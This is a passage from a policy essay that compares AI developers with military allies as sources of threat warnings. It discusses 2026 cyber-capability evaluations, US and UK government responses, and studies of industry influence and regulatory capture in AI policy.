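Delays are longest when the burdens fall unequally among allies. Flexible response placed the risk of a conventional war mainly on West Germans and required European governments to pay much of the cost, and NATO's consensus rule let France delay it until 1966.

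Rivalry between departments slows the later stages, when a government assigns the work and the money. The Canadian air force and the other services fought over the Arrow, and Washington had a similar dispute in 2026. The executive order of June gave a central role to the NSA and only a consulting one to the parent agency of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. According to Horizon, David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the order. CISA, which has to carry out much of the June order, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

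These conditions tend to occur together. In 1941, a war, a small circle of advisers and a modest first step all favoured fast adoption, while in the 1960s, high costs, a consensus rule and an untestable premise all favoured delay. There are too few cases to tell how much each condition contributed.

### Allies and AI developers as sources

| | Ally | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the outcome | Wants partners to spend more, host its forces or share its priorities | Wants sales, a reputation for caution and rules it can live with |
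| Access to evidence | Spies, satellites and intercepts, used against an adversary who hides | The model itself and records of its own users, but not of its rivals' users |
| Whether the receiver can check | Often the reasoning, seldom the sources | Capability, if testers get the model; forecasts and internal progress, hardly at all |
| Who can withdraw access | The ally's government | The developer or its home government |
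| Duty to share | Treaties to consult, but seldom to hand over raw intelligence | Mostly voluntary agreements; legal powers in the EU |
| Consequences for being wrong | Inquiries, lost trust and a share of the bill for unneeded forces | Lost trust and possibly restrictions, while others pay for most of the defences |

An ally normally warns about weapons that an adversary is building, but an AI developer may be building the capability it warns about. An intelligence service that forecasts an enemy missile in two years cannot bring that date forward by working harder, whereas a company that forecasts dangerous models within months is partly announcing its own plans. The company can also make its forecast less accurate by holding a model back, though some of the danger would remain because other developers are close behind. Joyce testified that criminals can get useful results from less advanced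 models by adding purpose-built software.

The company that describes a threat may also sell the remedy. Joyce's statement moves from attackers who use AI to Google's own system for finding and repairing flaws. A week after the British letter, the UK Government called on leading AI companies to help build national cyber defences. That commercial interest is a reason to want a second opinion from someone with nothing to sell, though it is not evidence that the companies exaggerated. Air forces have long both estimated the enemy bomber threat and requested interceptors to meet it, and some of their estimates were right.

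The larger developers can offer evidence beyond test scores. Google sees attacks on its own customers as well as misuse of its models, so Joyce could identify specific groups. A North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software exploits, and a group with suspected links to China had used AI agents against Asian technology firms. She said Google had confirmed only one case of attackers using AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw, but inferred that states must be doing significant similar work. That is plausible, but it infers intention from capability, the same reasoning that led American analysts to expect hundreds of Soviet missiles.

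A warning's wording can change as it passes from one body to another. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services a week after the ministers' letter. It said AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities, and in the next sentence called this a clear escalation. The ministers had described the same result as a large jump. Intelligence committees had the same problem with their allies' wording, but operators in 2026 could check AISI's published figures.

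Allies and AI developers both have only a weak duty to share threat information. NATO members promise to consult when one of them feels threatened, but Canada received less American intelligence on Iraq after it stayed out of the war. Developers share through voluntary agreements with governments and through a private channel among the Frontier Model Forum's members. Meserole asked Congress to strengthen that channel instead of creating new ones.

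RAND researchers have doubts about voluntary arrangements in a related field, the protection of AI models from theft and misuse. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts, and compared four ways to govern AI developers.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
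|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and governments might still learn little about what models can do under a regime that protects the models well. But the tools Mitch and colleagues listed for checking compliance would also help a government check a warning, and none of them depends on a company's goodwill. They include inspections, mandatory incident reports, government penetration tests and protection for whistleblowers.

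An ally that overstates a threat usually buys forces against it, so it pays for part of its own mistake. A developer that overstates a threat mainly risks its reputation, and a false reassurance would probably hurt it more than a false alarm. But investors can sue over material misstatements in the filing for a share offering, so Anthropic's November 2026 statement about accelerating progress, made in such a filing, carries legal weight that a blog post would not.

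### Research on industry influence over AI policy

Scholars usually discuss such interests as regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues say capture occurs only when a policy both goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

In early 2024, researchers interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and advocacy groups, most of them American, about which channels of influence mattered most. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

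| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured, though many worried about the level of influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors, which is the classic form of capture. The sample is small and the interviewees were giving opinions about events they had partly seen, but people with very different politics agreed that agenda-setting was important.

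Agenda-setting is the finding most relevant to threat models. One British interviewee described companies using workshops to shape which harms officials regard as important. The American order of June 2026, which sets a threshold only for cyber capability, fits this account. According to Horizon's guide, offices with experience of biological incidents would probably take a central role if an AI model caused a similar alarm in biology.

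*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines who described AI to legislators in six Senate hearings on AI oversight, held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their accounts of AI made some forms of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. An analysis of testimony can show whose framing senators heard, but not whether it changed any votes.

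In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal rules and consultations about AI, then used language models to extract every source cited. At equal length, comments from government bodies, universities, advocacy groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Self-citation was common in every group, and 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of it. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities.

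Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information. Their method may understate what companies supply, because they removed reports attached to comments and counted only what the comments themselves cited. Developers also seldom deliver their most important evidence through public comments. Anthropic's warning, for example, reached officials through briefings and tests, which do not appear in any docket.

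*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is much broader in scope. It lists 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and sponsorship to breaking existing law, and finds 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification, found in 16 percent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. The method makes these numbers less reliable. Two readers marked each article, and before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in 3 percent of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage.

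Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their list is best read as signs to look for. One sign is that governments adopt an industry's framing and give other views less attention. The British ministers repeated a developer's warning, but they relied on their own testers' results, so they are a poor example of capture. The letter was not capture either under Wei and colleagues' definition, because its advice served the public.

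Industry has more money and more lobbyists, which helps it get heard. *Generative Influence*, by the American campaign group Public Citizen, counts more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Most represented corporate interests. The count includes anyone who listed AI at least once, so it is a better measure of how widely lobbyists took up the subject than of how hard companies pushed.

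This research is mostly about whether companies weaken regulation and play down risks. A developer that publicly warns of a danger does nearly the opposite, and none of these studies traces such a warning from the company to a government decision.

### The evidence nobody else has

Defenders of the developers reply that these companies hold evidence no one else has and that withholding it would be worse. Wei and colleagues accept much of this, calling some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge and insight into the companies. Sharing evidence also has practical benefits. In the one case Google had confirmed, it worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw before the criminals could exploit it on a large scale. If Anthropic had released Mythos without a warning, defenders would have had less time to fix the flaws it could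 find.

Companies cause part of the scarcity of evidence themselves. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies are hard to study and regulate because they restrict access to the data needed for policy. Some restrictions are sensible, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But a company that could let independent testers see more cannot fairly cite its monopoly on evidence as a reason to trust it.

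The reply gives officials a reason to listen to a warning, but not to believe it without checking. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real. Suppose also that a developer would issue a warning nine times in ten if the danger were real and six times in ten if it were not, because the developer benefits from the publicity either way. Hearing the warning should raise the officials' confidence only to 60 percent. Now suppose an independent test detects a real danger nine times in ten and gives a false alarm one time in ten when there is no danger. A positive result alone would raise their confidence to 90 percent, and the warning and the test together would raise it to 93 percent, so nearly all the increase comes from the test. The warning is still valuable because it helps testers decide what to test for.

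### Limits of the analogy

For most governments, allies and developers are not separate sources. British testers found in September 2026 that a body that depends on an American developer also depends on Washington. The American government can compel a company on its own territory, as the export order of June 2026 showed, but no NATO member could compel Washington to open its files.

Competition among AI developers gives governments a check that they often lacked with allies. CAISI has agreements with five companies and can run the same test on all their models. In 1949, by contrast, the United States was the main source for both estimates that predicted a Soviet bomb in 1953. The five companies share some interests, so their agreement is weaker evidence about regulation than about what their models can do.

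Acting on an exaggerated warning about an adversary is also riskier than acting on one about a software flaw, because the adversary can react. A country that builds interceptors against bombers that do not exist wastes money and may provoke the other side into building real ones, whereas a company that repairs its software after an exaggerated warning has still removed a weakness. Acting on an exaggerated claim that a rival state is racing towards AGI could likewise provoke a reaction from the rival.

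Threat models from AI developers go out of date sooner than those from allies. The joint Canadian and American papers projected Soviet forces several years ahead, which gave planners time to negotiate every figure. A newer version of Mythos beat AISI's first results on the model after about a month, and Meserole told Congress that many public tests of cyber skill are close to useless because leading models now score so highly on them. If a committee took as long over an AI warning as NATO took over flexible response, it would be endorsing a description of models no longer in use.
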